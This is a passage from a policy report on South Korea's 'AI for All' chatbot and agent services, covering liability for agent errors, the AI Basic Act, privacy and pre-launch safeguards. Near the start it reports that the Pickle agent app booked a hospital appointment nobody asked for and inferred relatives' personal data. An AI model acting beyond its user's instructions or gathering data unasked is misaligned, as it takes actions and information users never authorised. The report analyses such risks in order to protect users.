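A user can check an answer for errors before acting on it, but an AI agent may act on an error before the user notices. Agents can also harm people who have never used them, as Kim Myung-joo, head of South Korea's AI Safety Institute, warned in 김 (2026), *AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다*.

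There have already been mishaps with Pickle, the private agent app whose calls the telecoms companies have restricted. 이 reports cases in which the app phoned a hospital to book an appointment the user had not asked for, and worked out personal information about a user's family from linked data.

Park Tae-woong, who heads the public-sector subcommittee of the National AI Strategy Committee, wants the agent's provider and the payment company to bear liability first when a transaction exceeds the user's explicit instructions. He said on 12 November that no such arrangement existed. He also objected to letting companies escape responsibility because they had disclosed that the service was AI or because the user had pressed a confirmation button, according to 안 (2026), in *AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?*.

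There is a good economic case for his proposal. Suppose an agent makes a million bookings a month at an average of 50,000 won, and one in a thousand is wrong. Without refunds, the errors would cost 50 million won a month, or 50 won per booking. The provider can absorb or insure against that cost, and can also reduce the number of errors. A user whose booking is wrong loses the whole 50,000 won and can do little about the error rate.

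The main difficulty is establishing what the user asked the agent to do. If the screen shows a train at nine and the agent buys a ticket for ten, the provider should pay. If the user approves the wrong train after seeing the correct details, the mistake is mostly hers. But a user who has approved a hundred correct bookings will probably stop reading the screen, so her approval alone is weak evidence that she understood the details. Some users may also falsely deny having asked for something. A reliable record would help in all these cases. Park wants one, along with a way for users to notice and stop an agent that does something they did not ask for.

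At a policy debate on 30 November, Kwon Eun-jeong, a law professor at Gachon University, outlined an AI user protection law that the broadcasting and communications regulator is planning. An AI agent would have to stay within the authority the user gave it, ask before important actions, keep records and stop at once on request. If it acted without the user's confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume the company was at fault, according to *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서, 2026). The company could presumably still escape liability by proving it had taken proper care, so the law may protect users less than Park's idea.

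Han Seung-hye, of an association of Korean internet companies, objected that service companies might have to answer for technical features they cannot change. This concern is fair for a small company that rents another company's model, but less persuasive for KT, which can choose its suppliers and negotiate the contracts. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor at the same event, expected ministries to need years just to consult each other. If so, the first agents in AI for All will probably launch before the law takes effect.

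KISDI, a state research institute for information and communications policy, is drafting a guide on what companies should explain to users of agents. The table lists the guide's eight items, with examples of what each could mean for a railway booking.

| What the company should explain | Possible meaning for a train ticket |
|---|---|
| What the agent does and how far its authority goes | It may buy a ticket but not cancel other bookings |
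| What it does automatically, and when the user must approve | The user approves the train and price before payment |
| Which personal data and outside services it uses | The railway company receives the passenger's details |
| Records of its actions and of changes | The user can see what it searched for, changed and bought |
| How to change its authority or stop it | The user can withdraw permission to pay |
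| How it makes decisions and recommendations | It puts the cheapest or the fastest train first |
| Its limits and what the user should check | The user should check the date and station |
| How to object and obtain redress | The user knows where to report a wrong ticket |

A user with all this information could avoid many mistakes but would still need to know who pays for errors. Only the guide's last item covers that. Cho Sung-eun of KISDI said in November that the draft guide was under outside review and not ready for release in 2026, so the companies will launch AI for All without a final version.

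### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Under Article 31, a company that offers the public a chatbot must tell users beforehand that the chatbot runs on AI and must label its output. *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽* (정, 2026), a column by the lawyer Lee Geun-woo, explains who owes which duties. The Act distinguishes companies that develop AI from those that build services on another company's AI, and one company can be both. SK Telecom is a developer when A.dot All uses SK Telecom's own A.X K2 model and a service company when A.dot All uses another firm's model. KT is a service company when it uses Upstage's Solar.

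KT probably does not become a developer by adding search and instructions to a general model, but it could by retraining the model for a substantially different purpose. Lee gives the example of a company that turns a general language model into one for assessing loans.

The notice matters most to people who phone A.dot All, because they could mistake a natural-sounding voice for a member of staff. But neither a notice nor a label would have saved the woman's pension.

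For "high-impact" AI, the Act imposes heavier duties, such as managing risks, explaining results and keeping a human in charge. The list of high-impact uses includes public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a public service. A chatbot that explains the pension rules does not make that decision, so it probably falls outside the category, even though its answer may determine whether someone applies. SK Telecom's health functions are closer to qualifying as high-impact, since the list also covers parts of health care.

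For high-impact AI, the Act's decree lets a service company rely on measures the developer has taken, unless the service company makes a major change to how the AI works. The service company must still arrange human supervision, keep documents and be able to show that the developer took those measures. The developer only has to make an effort to cooperate, so KT would need a contract that entitles it to Upstage's documents. The same contract could settle who pays for an error.

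Enforcement will be light at first. The government set a grace period of at least one year, and AI for All will launch within it. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) describes the Act as a mix of European protection of rights and American promotion of industry, with more emphasis on industry.

Legislators have proposed several changes. A June bill would make companies define an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). Another would let people demand an explanation or review of an AI's judgement in public services, according to *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (김, 2026). The second bill could eventually help someone whose benefit claim an AI had rejected, but it might not help the woman who never applied, since no office would have made a decision about her.

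### Location, health records and chat logs

The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, does not appear to have published an opinion on AI for All. On 7 December its chair, Song Kyung-hee, said that AI agents in general should access only the minimum information they need to carry out an instruction, because taking more could amount to collecting data without consent. 안 (2026) reports in *AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야* that the commission will publish a guide to personal data in agents later in December.

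The principle is easiest to apply to location. A company needs the user's consent to use her personal location data, and she can withdraw that consent. The service needs her approximate current location to find a clinic that is open tonight, but only the name of her district to explain the district's rent support. Neither task justifies a record of her movements, although such a record would be useful for the location-based suggestions Bae has described.

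Health information is "sensitive" under the Personal Information Protection Act, so a company generally needs separate consent or specific legal permission to use it. SK Telecom can ask for that consent when a user links her check-up results and prescriptions. Ordinary conversation is harder to handle. A user who asks which benefits she can claim now that she needs dialysis puts health data into a general chat log without opening a health function. An agent might also infer an illness from a series of hospital bookings. Six of the organisations in Kim Byoung-pil's survey said it was unclear for what purposes they could use information that an AI had generated or combined.

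Deleting chat logs protects users' privacy but can destroy evidence they need to claim compensation. The Act requires a company to destroy personal data it no longer needs, and early deletion limits the damage from a leak. But the woman with the pension claim might discover the mistake a year later, and if KT had deleted the conversation after three months, she would have lost her best evidence. Six organisations in the survey were unsure how long to keep chat records and an agent's long-term memory. The companies could reduce this conflict by letting users download their conversations and by storing their own records separately, with restricted access and a fixed deletion date.

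The ministry promised in July that the logs would be used to train models only with users' consent or after identifying information was removed. The companies cannot refuse to serve someone just because she withholds data the service does not need, so a user who refuses to let her records be used for training, or turns down any payment for them, should still get the basic service.

A third route may open on 9 March 2027, when an amendment to the Act takes effect. According to *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려* (박, 2026), it will allow personal data to be used to develop AI without anonymising them or replacing names with codes. Companies developing technology with a high risk to privacy would have to assess the danger first and strictly control access. The commission's draft decree of 23 November would also make them name a responsible person and destroy the data once they no longer need them, as 박 reported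 in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*. The draft sets out how the commission would review and decide on such uses. It is unclear whether the commission would approve the use of AI for All's chat logs. The ministry should tell users before the launch whether its July promise will still hold after March.

The companies' security records are another reason for caution. In 2025 the commission fined SK Telecom about 134.8 billion won after a leak of SIM card data from some 23 million users. Song said the commission might impose further penalties on KT over an alleged cover-up of a breach. Police concluded that false reports and the disposal of servers were deliberate, and referred KT's former head of information security and others to prosecutors. LG Uplus, a member of Kakao's team, disposed of a server before an investigation began, and the commission is awaiting the outcome of the inquiry into the disposal.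 These cases weaken President Lee's argument for keeping Korean data under Korean management, because domestic storage makes it easier for the regulator to investigate but does not prevent leaks.

### Safeguards before launch

NIPA's head, Park Yoon-kyu, admitted in November that the agency had not given much weight to agent problems when it first planned AI for All. He now expected the companies to present stronger measures on privacy and side effects. Moon Jang-won, head of NIPA's AI utilisation division, said the three companies were sharing information on privacy, security and guardrails (limits on what the AI may say or do) and discussing how to manage the risks. NIPA is considering those risks at the design stage because it expects many outside agents to connect later. It has not published a common list of safeguards that each service must meet before 15 December.

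The companies have made some commitments of their own. SK Telecom wants users to approve actions, and KT will at first explain official forms without filling them in. Kakao has published the most detailed procedure, described in *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게* (최, 2026). Its staff are to identify what a service does, screen it for risks and then check the controls. The checklist covers who is in control, the agent's goals, its authority, the resources it draws on, its interactions and risks to children. Kakao plans to start using the checklist before the end of the year, but has not said whether TokTok Baksa must pass it before opening.

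The AI Safety Institute can test services but has no power to approve or stop a launch. Kim Myung-joo said the institute had taken part in an evaluation at Kakao before the company deployed AI, though he did not connect this with TokTok Baksa. The institute hopes to open a website early in 2027 where the public can report harm and get help finding the right authority. Users of AI for All will need a similar service from the day it launches.

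For now, the main protection is the decision to launch with chatbots and add agents in stages. 최 and 윤 linked this to growing concern about the side effects of agents. Caution is probably not the only reason, since many connections to public systems are not ready. Delaying agents keeps most payments and applications out of the first version and gives the companies time to find faults in the simpler functions.

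It does not address Kim Jang-gyeom's pension case, which could arise with a chatbot alone. If one answer in a million caused somebody to lose a benefit, there would still be about 25 cases a day with this year's state chips in full use. The terms of use and access to records therefore need to be ready for the chatbot, before any agent is released.

The order in which NIPA adds agents also matters. Kim Myung-joo distinguishes errors that people can easily correct from actions that are hard to undo, and wants a person to approve spending and the deletion of important files. By that standard, KTX booking, planned for 2027, is a reasonable early choice, because a passenger can usually return a wrong ticket before departure, sometimes for a fee. An application that misstates someone's income could cause more lasting trouble. NIPA has said it will admit outside agent companies once privacy and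 security arrangements are in place. It could hold the three consortia's own agents to the same condition and also require a working compensation procedure.
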